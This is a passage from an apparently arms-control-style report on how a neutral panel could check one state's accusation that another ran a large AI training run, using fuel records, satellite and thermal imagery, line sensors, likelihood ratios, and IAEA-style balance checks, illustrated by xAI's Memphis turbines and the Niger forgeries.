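A U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites that July. The substations at both were much as Reeves had deduced, and his figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was about 10% too high, which implies a true value near 910 MW. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the flight could not test the estimate for that site. The check compared two CIA estimates, since the plane photographed equipment and did not measure power use. In CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls having long been convinced that good photographs of a uranium plant would reveal how much electricity it used.

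Reeves's task was easier than the panel's would be. The CIA's later report *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* estimated that about 6,500 MW of generating capacity was available in the region, so the Verkh Neyvinsk plant alone accounted for about 15% of it. The plant also ran for years, while state A's file describes a load lasting about three months. Lines and substations show how much power a site can receive, but not whether it used that power between April and July.

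His method could still refute a careless forgery. If satellite pictures showed that the accused site had only one line, able to carry 100 MW, then 376 MW could not have reached it through the grid. Several governments and companies outside state B could supply such pictures. But a site with enough line capacity would pass the test even if no chips had ever run there.

Reeves had estimated the power use of the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura without knowing its purpose. The Soviet Union built and stored nuclear weapons there.

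## Would fuel deliveries and power-plant output expose a forged load?

A grid operator can hide a real 376 MW load by reporting less generation, but the power plants will still have burned fuel to supply it. If state A invented the load, the plants burned no fuel for it. Fuel deliveries are harder to falsify than a load table because they involve mines, railways, pipelines and ships, some of which may be outside both states. How much the panel can learn from fuel deliveries depends mainly on whether the accused site took its power from the grid or generated its own.

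### Turning the run into fuel

The 376 MW example uses about 9,000 MWh a day. To calculate how much fuel that takes, the panel needs the power plant's heat rate, which is the heat it uses to generate one kilowatt-hour (kWh). American engineers measure heat in British thermal units (Btu). One kWh equals 3,412 Btu, so a plant with a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kWh turns about 49% of the fuel's heat into electricity.

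For an efficient gas plant with that heat rate:

1. The site uses 9.024 million kWh a day. At 7,000 Btu each, that takes 63.2 billion Btu.
2. A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the plant burns about 61 million cubic feet a day.

A coal plant with a heat rate of 10,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour needs 94.8 billion Btu of fuel a day. If its coal contains 19.5 million Btu per short ton, the plant burns about 4,860 tons a day. A long coal train carries roughly 12,000 tons, so the plant needs one every two and a half days, or about 40 during the run.

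| Source of power | Assumed heat rate (Btu per kWh) | 376 MW, per day | 3.8 MW, per day | 0.4 MW, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas plant | 7,000 | 61 million cubic feet | 610,000 cubic feet | 61,000 cubic feet |
| Simple gas turbine | 10,000 | 87 million cubic feet | 870,000 cubic feet | 87,000 cubic feet |
| Coal plant | 10,500 | 4,860 tons | 49 tons | 5 tons |
| Diesel generators | 10,000 | 660,000 gallons | 6,600 gallons | 660 gallons |

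These heat rates are typical values. Real plants differ, and the energy content of coal varies even more. The plant would burn about 5,400 tons a day of low-energy coal (17.6 million Btu per ton) or about 3,900 tons a day of high-energy coal (24 million Btu per ton). Losses in the wires between the plant and the site might add another 5%.

### When the power comes through the grid

Fuel records don't show which customer used the electricity. When a new load appears, the operator raises output at the plants with the cheapest spare capacity, which may be hundreds of miles away. One coal plant might burn all 4,860 tons, or forty plants might each generate 9.4 MW more than usual.

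Some of the extra power may leave no trace in fuel records. A hydroelectric station burns no fuel. It passes more water through its turbines to generate more power, but rainfall also changes the flow. Nuclear plants usually run at full power already, so other plants must supply a new load. If state B imports the power, plants in another country burn the fuel.

Coal stockpiles also separate the date of delivery from the date of use. A plant with 300,000 tons in its yard could supply the whole example for about two months without a single extra train. The panel therefore has to calculate

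fuel burned = deliveries + stock at the start − stock at the end

Suppose a plant receives 400,000 tons of coal during the alleged run while its pile shrinks from 300,000 to 200,000 tons. The plant burned 500,000 tons, enough for an average output of about 387 MW at the heat rate above. If the operator's log shows the plant producing 763 MW, including 376 MW for the accused site, the coal accounts for only about half of the logged output. Gas is simpler to check because most gas plants store little or none on site, so their daily deliveries closely follow their output.

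Across a region, the errors in fuel data can be as large as the load in dispute. Ackerman and Sundquist (2008) cite estimates that figures for carbon dioxide (CO2) from American fossil fuels are accurate to within 5%, or 3 to 4% by month. For a region that generates 10,000 MW from fossil fuels, those margins are 300 to 500 MW. Most of the error is systematic, so it should largely cancel out in a comparison over time. The panel would still have to allow for the weather and other customers' demand, as it does with regional load.

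Checking fuel deliveries and power-plant output is pointless for the smaller runs, because the coal for the 10^25 FLOP run would fill less than half a railcar a day.

### What plants and pipelines report

The United States has unusually detailed public records of this kind.

| Record | What it contains | Usual delay | Who supplies the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-923 | Fuel received, burned and stored, and electricity generated, by month | About two months | The power plant |
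| Hourly stack data | Output and emissions for each hour | Two to three months, in quarterly batches | The power plant |
| Interstate pipeline postings | Gas scheduled for delivery at each point | Less than a day | The pipeline company |

The stack data generally come from instruments in the smokestack and cover about 96% of American fossil-fuel generation, according to a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2020). Catalyst Cooperative's *EPA Hourly Continuous Emission Monitoring System (CEMS)* describes records that go back to 1995 and list each unit's hourly output and emissions.

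The panel can check the plant's reported emissions against its reported output. The efficient gas plant emits about 0.41 tons of CO2 per MWh. Suppose it generates 676 MW, and someone changes the reported output to 300 MW to hide the accused site's share. If the reported emissions are unchanged, the plant will appear to emit 0.92 tons per MWh, more than double its normal rate and not far below that of a coal plant. The forger would therefore have to change the emissions records too, and then the fuel delivery records.

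One party may be able to do all of that. EPA (2021) explains that power plants install and maintain their own emissions monitors and submit the readings every quarter. When a monitor fails, the plant reports substitute values, which make up less than 1% of the emissions data. If state B has a similar system and owns its power plants, the stack data are no more independent than the operator's load figures.

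Gas deliveries are a better check because the pipeline company usually has no connection to the plant's owner. But American pipelines post scheduled deliveries, which can differ from what flowed. The postings also don't identify every user. If a city utility distributes the gas, the posting shows only the city's total.

State B may publish none of this, but if it imports its fuel, the exporters will have their own records. The gas for the whole 376 MW example would fill about two large liquefied-gas tankers, and the coal about six bulk carriers. In a country that receives hundreds of such ships a year, nobody could link those few to one data center.

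### Looking at plants from space

Satellite photographs can show how a coal pile changes between two dates. The 486,000 tons in the 100-day example would form a pile 30 feet high covering about 15 acres. Analysts can estimate a pile's volume from its outline and height. But clouds may hide the pile on the relevant dates, and trains may refill it between photographs.

Smoke and steam can show whether a plant was running. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions around the world, has used software to estimate plants' activity from satellite images. For 65 American power plants in 2019, its estimates averaged about 1% below those in a separate inventory called Vulcan. Errors at individual plants were far larger, with a standard deviation of 46%. For a plant that normally generates 1,000 MW, an error of that size is 460 MW, more than the load in dispute.

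Climate TRACE had no image-based estimate for another 1,726 American facilities. It assumed that most of them ran at a national average rate, and its figures were on average 50% too low. Only 151 of the facilities had estimates within 20% of the inventory's value. The panel should ask how an estimate was made before treating it as a satellite measurement.

Photographs are more useful for yes-or-no questions. If state A's account depends on a particular power plant, and photographs from several days in May show no plume and an untouched coal pile, that plant probably wasn't supplying the site.

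### When the fuel reaches the site itself

A data center that generates its own power needs fuel delivered to the site. Simple gas turbines supplying 376 MW would burn about 87 million cubic feet of gas a day, which requires a substantial pipeline. Diesel generators supplying the same power would need about 73 tanker trucks a day, each carrying 9,000 gallons, for more than three months. An accuser who alleges on-site generation at a place with neither a gas pipeline nor that truck traffic is almost certainly wrong.

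For state A's file, this test would matter only if state A changed its story and alleged on-site generation.

An on-site power plant is also hard to hide from people nearby. Scientific American describes xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi, as having metal stacks that rise above a fence, shimmering exhaust and a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall barely muffles.

Fuel deliveries would not expose a small run. The 10^25 run would need less than one truckload of diesel a day, and the 10^24 run about one every two weeks. Many hospitals and factories receive fuel that often for their backup generators. Official monitoring can also miss small generators. In the United States, the main stack-monitoring program generally covers generators above 25 MW that produce electricity for sale, so a private plant made up of smaller turbines may not appear in its data.

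### The turbines in Memphis

In 2025, outsiders checked how much power xAI was generating on site at its Colossus data center in Memphis. The site's existing substation could supply only 8 MW at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. It also built a gas main to feed them, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*.

*‘How come I can’t breathe?’* (Wittenberg, 2025) describes how the number of known turbines grew. In the summer of 2024, local officials suggested there were 18. In January 2025, xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines of 16 MW each. At the end of March, environmental groups photographed 35 from the air.

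Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, replied that only 15 turbines were on and that the company was storing the others at the site (quoted in Taipei Times, 2025). In late April, the environmental groups flew a plane with a thermal camera over the site, and the images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat.

No official or company representative whom reporters approached offered another explanation for the heat. The mayor, the county health department and xAI did not respond to Taipei Times. xAI's environmental consultant argued at a public webinar that temporary turbines need no permit for up to 364 days, and Fortune (2025) reported the company's statement that its temporary units complied with all applicable laws. Both statements were about whether the turbines were legal, not whether they were running. The health department's director said her office first learned of the turbines when the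 Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group, asked for a copy of the permit.

The thermal images refuted the mayor's count, at least for the time of the flight, but they showed only that turbines were hot, not how many megawatts they produced. Oil & Gas Watch reports a total capacity of 421 MW for all 35 turbines, so 33 of average size could have produced up to about 400 MW. They could also have been running at half power. The mayor's 15 turbines, at 16 MW each, could have produced no more than 240 MW. If someone had accused xAI of running the 376 MW example on these turbines alone, the mayor's count would have ruled it out, while the thermal images would have left it possible.

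Even careful reporting contains errors that affect this arithmetic. Wittenberg gives an output of 420 MW for the 15 turbines in the permit application, but her own figure of 16 MW each would give 240 MW, and 420 MW is almost exactly the capacity reported for all 35. The Taipei Times reports that satellite images revealed the 35 turbines, whereas Wittenberg describes a flight. A panel would need the original images, with their dates and locations.

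Journalists repeated the method in January 2026 at Southaven, where xAI had parked 27 turbines to power its second data center. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that thermal drone images showed 15 of them running. The state regulator did not dispute this, but said the turbines were exempt from permits because they were mobile. xAI did not comment. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the combined capacity of the 27 turbines at nearly 500 MW. If they were all the same size, 15 could have produced up to about 280 MW.

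Gillies's *Inside the reporting* describes how Floodlight's reporter, Evan Simon, had three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, check the drone images. Simon also obtained emails between xAI's consultants and the regulator, which confirmed that 27 turbines were on the site. Public records showed that 18 of them had run since at least November. The emails and records covered months outside the drone's short flight.

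Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, later reported, from regulators' emails, that xAI had installed even more turbines for its second data center, 59 in total. In November, a judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over the Southaven turbines (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). If the case continues, the court could order xAI to hand over its fuel and operating records.

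The panel would have few of these advantages in state B. Simon could fly a drone as long as he had a license and stayed below an altitude limit, and a neighbor who wanted to help let him take off from the backyard. A hostile government would not let an accuser fly a camera over its data centers, so the panel would have to rely mostly on satellites. The thermal sensors on Landsat, the main American public satellites for land images, divide the ground into squares about 100 meters wide, which is too coarse to count turbines in a row.

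### Reading a power line from outside the fence

A sensor beside a power line can estimate the load without fuel records. Genscape, an American company, developed such sensors for electricity traders, who wanted to know how much electricity power plants were producing when the owners would not tell them. *Apparatus and method for the measurement and monitoring of electrical power generation*, by the inventors Lapinski and Hill, describes how the sensors work.

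A high-voltage line normally has three conductors, each carrying current a third of a cycle out of step with the others. Their magnetic fields would almost cancel out if the conductors were side by side, but they have to hang several meters apart, so some of the field remains. Two coils near the line measure the field's horizontal and vertical parts, and a metal plate measures the effect of the line's voltage. Once the installer has measured the conductors' positions, a computer can calculate how much power is flowing and in which direction. Adding up the flows on every line connected to a plant gives its output, and the same method gives a customer's consumption. Another patent, *Apparatus and method for monitoring power and current flow*, explicitly covers the power that a facility consumes.

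For three conductors side by side, the field at a distance much greater than their spacing is approximately

B = √3 × μ₀ × I × d / (2π × r²)

where I is the current in each conductor, d is the spacing between neighboring conductors, r is the distance from the line to the sensor, and μ₀ is a physical constant.

If a single 230-kilovolt line carries the 376 MW in the example, the current is about 944 amperes. With the conductors 7 meters apart and the sensor 30 meters away, the line's magnetic field at the sensor is about 2.5 microteslas, a twentieth of the Earth's. The sensor can easily distinguish the line's field because it reverses direction many times a second and the Earth's does not.

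Lapinski and Hill worry about sagging lines because the formula depends on r². Conductors expand and hang lower when they are hot. If they sag one meter closer to the sensor and nobody corrects for it, the reading rises by about 7%, or 26 MW in this example. Even with that error, a site drawing 376 MW would be hard to mistake for an idle one. A 3.8 MW load on the same line, however, would produce a field of only about 0.025 microteslas, which ordinary wiring in a nearby building can exceed. Smaller sites also tend to get their power through local lines shared with other customers, or through buried cables.

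Commercial networks of these sensors are already large. Wood Mackenzie advertises that its *North America Power Solutions*, which includes Genscape's former products, covers more than 580 power plants and 2,065 transmission lines. Yes Energy, a competitor, says its magnetic sensors update every 60 seconds and are highly reliable. In 2025, it also began selling readings for data centers and cryptocurrency mines (Bennitt, 2025, in *From Data Centers to Crypto Facilities*). These are the sellers' own claims, so the panel should ask how closely each sensor's readings matched a utility's meter on the same line.

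The sensors can be installed without entering a substation, but they still need a legal site, and Lapinski and Hill note that access to nearby property limits where they can go. In the United States, a company can rent part of a farmer's field. In state B, a foreign government that hid a sensor beside a power line would be spying, and it would have as much trouble proving where its data came from as state A has with its file. A commercial sensor installed before the dispute would be much better evidence.

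### What a forger could fake, and what only the past can supply

A forger can write delivery receipts, fuel invoices and plant logs at any time. State A could also choose dates when the region's power plants were already running hard, perhaps during a heat wave, and claim that part of their output went to the accused site. The fuel records would then be consistent with the accusation without supporting it.

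State B could hide a real run by drawing down coal piles, using more hydroelectric power, or reporting false figures from plants it owns. Each can leave other evidence, such as a shrinking pile in photographs, a low reservoir, or an exporter's invoice that doesn't match the plant's records.

Neither state can now photograph a coal yard as it was on a past day in April. A state can alter its own copy of an old photograph, but the panel can ask the satellite company for the original. The panel can likewise check a state's copies of pipeline postings and sensor readings against those that outsiders have downloaded and traders have bought. State A could hardly have made all of these sources show a load that did not exist.

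Missing satellite images or sensor readings mean little, because there may have been no satellite overhead on a clear day and no company sensor near the line. But if a trader had a sensor beside the only line to the accused site that spring, and it recorded 5 MW in the hours when state A's file shows 376 MW, the panel would have good reason to reject the file.

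## How should an investigator weigh the signals, and who can be trusted to supply them?

A trader's sensor beside the only power line to the site could nearly settle the dispute by itself, but the panel will rarely have one. It will more often have several weaker signals, some from people with a stake in the result. The value of each signal depends on what the forger was able to change.

### Three forgers

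A forger outside the utility can invent a bill or edit a copied log, but cannot change the utility's own records. An insider, such as an employee with editing rights or a hacker using that employee's password, can make the utility's database match the forged file, but cannot change other companies' records. The most powerful forger is a state that controls its whole grid and can order the utility, the grid operator and the power plants to change their records together. In this dispute, only state B can do that, and it has more reason to delete a real load than to invent one.

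The table gives the smallest of three loads (0.4, 4 and 376 MW) at which each test would probably expose a careful forger. The entries are judgments based on the limits of each test, not experimental results.

| Test | Outsider invents a load | Insider adds a load | State B deletes a real load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic within the file | None | None | None |
| Copies that left the utility before the dispute | 0.4 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.4 MW |
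| Other companies' meters on the lines feeding the site | 4 MW | 4 MW | None, if state B controls those companies |
| ENF match | 0.4 MW, but only if the forger invented the frequency data | None | None |
| Grid frequency at sudden stops | 376 MW | 376 MW | None |
| Regional load before, during and after the run | 376 MW | 376 MW | None |
| Fuel and power-plant output | 376 MW, if the file names a plant | 376 MW, if the file names a plant | 376 MW, if the site generates its own power |
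| An outside company's sensor on the site's line | 376 MW | 376 MW | 376 MW |

A 10^24 FLOP run draws 0.4 MW, and no physical measurement of a load that small helps. The panel would depend on old copies of the records, and there may be none outside the utility for such a small customer. Against state B, evidence is useful only if state B could not reach it, whatever the size of the load.

### Putting a number on a test

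Forensic scientists express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the finding if one account is true, divided by its probability if the rival account is true. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Communicating uncertainty* gives the example of fibers that lend 50 times more support to the claim that something happened in the living room than to the claim that it happened in the bedroom. To use the ratio, the panel multiplies it by the odds it held before the test:

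odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, quote a European guideline under which the expert assesses the value of the findings but gives no opinion on which account is true. An engineer would therefore report the ratio, and the panel would supply the starting odds.

In the earlier ENF example, which used illustrative figures, a match multiplied the odds that a log was genuine by 1.4 and a mismatch divided them by 30. How much either result affects the verdict depends on what the panel believed beforehand.

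| Panel's belief that the log is genuine | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 1% |
| 50% | 59% | 3% |
| 80% | 85% | 12% |

The match barely changes anyone's mind, while the mismatch would persuade even a panel that had mostly believed state A. But the ratio of 30 assumes that only 1% of genuine logs fail the test. If clock errors and noise made 5% fail, the ratio would drop to 6, and an undecided panel would still give the log a 14% chance of being genuine. The failure rate also varies between recordings. *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings* finds that noise can determine whether a time stamp can be checked, and that the length of the recording matters more than the length of the reference. The engineer should estimate the ratio for the log in question and report a range, such as 6 to 30.

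Combining signals is harder. Suppose state A produces two records from the regional operator's control room, one of power on the site's line and one of power through the substation. Each would show the 376 MW in 95% of cases if the load was real and in 10% if it was not, so each has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If the two records were independent, their combined ratio would be 9.5 × 9.5, or about 90, and an undecided panel would become 99% sure that the load was real.

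The two records are not independent, because anyone who could falsify one could probably falsify the other. Suppose that when the first record shows a false load, the second also shows it 90% of the time. The second record's likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06. An undecided panel's confidence that the load is real rises to 90.5% with one record and 90.9% with both.

The panel will never know these percentages exactly, but it can ask who would have had to cooperate to falsify both records. One employee might be able to falsify both a utility's bill and its meter database, while falsifying both an operator's log and a frequency recording made in a neutral country's embassy would take people working for two governments.

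The panel also needs separate odds for each of its three questions. An ENF mismatch is evidence about whether the log is genuine, while a sensor beside the line provides evidence about whether the load was real, so the panel should not multiply their likelihood ratios into one overall probability of guilt.

### The Niger documents

In 2002 and 2003, one set of forged letters looked like several sources. The letters appeared to show that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA issued three reports on the supposed deal, all drawn from one foreign intelligence service. In November 2002, a French official told American diplomats that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. In March 2003, the United States learned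 that France had relied on the same forged documents.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, was the neutral body in this case. It received the evidence late.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 9, 2002 | An Italian journalist gives copies to the US embassy in Rome |
| December 19 | The State Department publicly accuses Iraq, and the IAEA asks for the evidence |
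| January 28, 2003 | President Bush repeats a British claim that Iraq sought uranium in Africa |
| February 4 | The United States gives the IAEA the evidence |
| March 3 | The IAEA tells the United States that the documents are forged |
| March 7 | The IAEA tells the Security Council |
| March 19 | The invasion of Iraq begins |

American officials had the forged Niger uranium documents for 118 days before the IAEA received them. The IAEA reported back in 27 days, and Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* says the agency's team needed only a few hours to see that they were fake. One letter from October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

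In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the IAEA explained that it reached its conclusion by questioning the governments of Iraq and Niger and comparing the documents' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. Outside experts agreed with the conclusion.

If the IAEA had received the documents in October and worked at the same pace, it would have had an answer by early November, before the public accusation and the president's speech. That might not have prevented the war. The CIA accepted the finding on March 11, but Vice President Cheney still said on March 16 that the IAEA was wrong about Iraq's nuclear program. Early access would at least have kept the forged documents out of the debate while governments were deciding what to do.

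The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) said that nobody could conclude from the forged documents that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. Similarly, a panel that exposed state A's log as a forgery could not conclude from it that the load had never existed.

The panel should not expect such a quick answer, because the Niger letters were crude and the IAEA had genuine letters to compare them with. To test state A's file the same way, the panel would need genuine logs from the same control room and months, and only state B could supply most of them.

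### The accused state's difficulty

If the file is false, state B holds the best evidence against it, including the site's meter data and the substation's readings, but state A will say that state B altered them. State B could make that claim less plausible by opening the records of the whole region, because an altered reading at one site would have to fit thousands of others. But those records would also show the loads of military bases, weapons plants and factories. A government might refuse to open them for that reason, since the CIA used information about power supplies to study Soviet uranium enrichment.

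A refusal is therefore weak evidence. If, for illustration, 60% of innocent states and 80% of guilty ones would refuse, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a state does not cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation does, or make the refusal itself a violation. Such a rule would stop a guilty state from stalling, but it would also help forgers, because a weak forgery could force state B to choose between exposing its military loads and being presumed guilty. States that adopt the rule should first require the accuser's evidence to pass some independent test, and should limit the demand to the data needed to answer the accusation.

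State B may have to reveal very little. If the transformer supplying the site never carried more than 50 MW, its readings alone would refute the alleged 376 MW, and state B would not have to reveal any other customer's load. The panel could then check the running total on the transformer's meter. At 50 MW, a full year comes to at most 438,000 MWh, less than half of what the alleged run would have used in 100 days. The panel would need a trustworthy reading from before the alleged run and would have to make sure nobody had replaced the meter.

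If the panel needs more data, state B might let a computer examine it without any person seeing it. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, that can run calculations without exposing private data. They designed it for checking AI development, but it could also run consistency tests on state B's readings and release only the results. These tests would have the same limits as any other consistency tests.

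### The accuser's difficulty

The original file is the most useful version for the panel, but releasing it also puts State A's source at the greatest risk. Its column names, gaps and number of decimal places might reveal which computer produced it, and the utility might then be able to use its access logs to identify who exported it. A retyped copy protects the source but removes details that could help the panel distinguish a stolen file from an invented one.

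State A could let the panel's experts examine the original in a building that state A controls. But state B would then have to respond to evidence it had not seen. Its engineers are the people most likely to notice that a feeder has the wrong number or that a transformer was out of service that week. As a compromise, the panel could choose a few hours at random and show state B only the site's readings for those hours. Even that might help state B find the source, so the panel would have to agree on the procedure with state A beforehand.

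With almost no effort, state A can give the panel a cryptographic hash of the file on the first day. The hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters a single digit, so state A cannot quietly correct the file after hearing state B's reply.

State A should also disclose its own doubts. The United States expressed concern about the Niger documents when it handed them to the IAEA, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The Arms Control Association records that the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned other agencies the previous October that it seriously doubted the documents were authentic.

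### How the IAEA checks a state's declarations

The IAEA rarely has to start from a stolen file. Its *Information collection and evaluation* lists three sources: what a state declares about itself, what inspectors collect, and other information such as publications and satellite images. Declarations make up the great majority of the information, and reports from other states or organizations a very small part. The IAEA validates those reports and compares them with its other information. It also checks whether a state's declarations agree with each other and with the agency's own data, and asks the state about any mismatch.

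For nuclear material, the main check is an equation from the IAEA's safeguards glossary:

material unaccounted for = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

Where inspectors can count separate items, the count should match the records exactly. Plants that process powders or liquids normally show a small difference because measurements have errors. The glossary lists an expected uncertainty of about 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant. Inspectors also compare the sender's and receiver's figures for each shipment. If the sender reports 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 95, someone has to explain the 5-kilogram difference.

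A panel could write a similar equation for a region's electricity. If it ignores the small amount that batteries and reservoirs can store,

electricity unaccounted for = generation + imports − exports − customers' metered use − losses

Suppose a region generates 10,000 MW and imports 500 MW, while its customers use 10,000 MW and its wires lose 500 MW. The balance, supply minus use and losses, is zero. If an insider adds 376 MW to one customer's readings and changes nothing else, the balance becomes −376 MW, because customers appear to have used power that nobody supplied. If state B deletes a real 376 MW training run from the customer records, the balance becomes +376 MW. Either figure would stand out against an uncertainty of 1% of supply, or about 105 MW. A false 4 MW load would not, and if state B also reduced the generation figures by 376 MW, the balance would return to zero.

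*Advanced Algorithms for Scrutiny of Mandatory State Reports Declarations to the IAEA* extends this check by treating a state's whole nuclear fuel cycle as one system. A grid version would compare fuel, generation, cross-border flows and customer use together.

Even cooperative states produce records that are hard to match. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (2016) reports that states sent the IAEA records of about 500,000 transfers of nuclear material a year. Software could pair the sender's and receiver's reports for about 95% of domestic transfers, but for only 25% of those between countries. Neighboring grid operators should therefore agree on clocks, units and names for their lines before a panel compares their data. They should also adopt the IAEA's rule that every correction must identify the entry it corrects, which would make undisclosed edits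 to old load data easier to find.

The panel would need regular declarations made before the dispute, some measurements of its own, and the right to question state B. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools for how they might apply to AI. It rates one of them, a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data center, as hard to achieve, because it requires a central body with the power to demand the information. Declarations about the grid would face the same obstacle.

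Krawec thinks a public database of AI-related information would be much easier, because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent. The researchers could also include grid data. If they downloaded every published load and border-flow table each day, a later panel could see what the figures were before anyone had a reason to change them.

### Preparing evidence before a dispute

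States could also agree in advance to create records that are harder to forge. The amounts below are assumptions meant to show the scale of the cost, not suppliers' prices.

A meter can digitally sign each reading with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the reading came from that meter and has not been changed since. This would stop outsiders from forging readings and insiders from editing old ones unnoticed. The upper estimate for the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide is 1,325. Installing a meter at each would cost about $130 million, at $100,000 per meter.

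The main objection is that a signature does not show that the meter measured all the power. State B could run a second cable around the meter or generate power on site. It could also extract the key and sign false readings. Experts from both sides could vet and seal the meters, but then each state would have to let a rival inspect equipment connected to its grid.

The utility could time-stamp its records by sending a hash of its load data each day to an outside body, which would record the date. The readings would stay with the utility. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so a year of daily hashes would take up about 12 kilobytes. Most of the cost would come from storing the original files safely for years. If the utility hashed each meter's data separately, it could later prove that one site's readings hadn't been changed since they were time-stamped, without revealing any others.

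State B could start doing this alone and would benefit from it. If state A claimed that state B had erased a load from its records after being accused, state B could show that the records had not changed since the day it made them. But a time stamp does not show that a record was accurate in the first place. A state planning a secret run could submit false figures from the first day, although it would have to choose them before knowing what evidence others would find. It might also submit two versions and later reveal the more convenient one. The outside body should therefore accept only one hash per meter per day and record any correction as a new entry.

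If the two states jointly owned the frequency recorders on each other's grids and both kept copies of the data, neither could secretly alter the reference used for ENF analysis. Twenty recorders at $5,000 each would cost $100,000, and maintenance would probably cost more over time. A host state could feed one recorder a false signal, but its readings would then differ from those of the other recorders on the same grid.

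These sensors could help date a log or check for a sudden stop in the 376 MW example, but they would show little else about load. Some governments would also object to foreign instruments in their territory, even ones that measure only what can be measured at a wall socket.

An investigating panel with access to neighboring grid operators' tie-line data could quickly check whether imported electricity had supplied the alleged training run. Tie lines, which connect two operators' areas, already have meters, so the equipment would cost little. The main expense would be negotiating access, protecting commercially sensitive data and reconciling the two sides' records.

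However, the data would not show a training run powered entirely by state B's own plants, and the neighbor may have an interest in the dispute.
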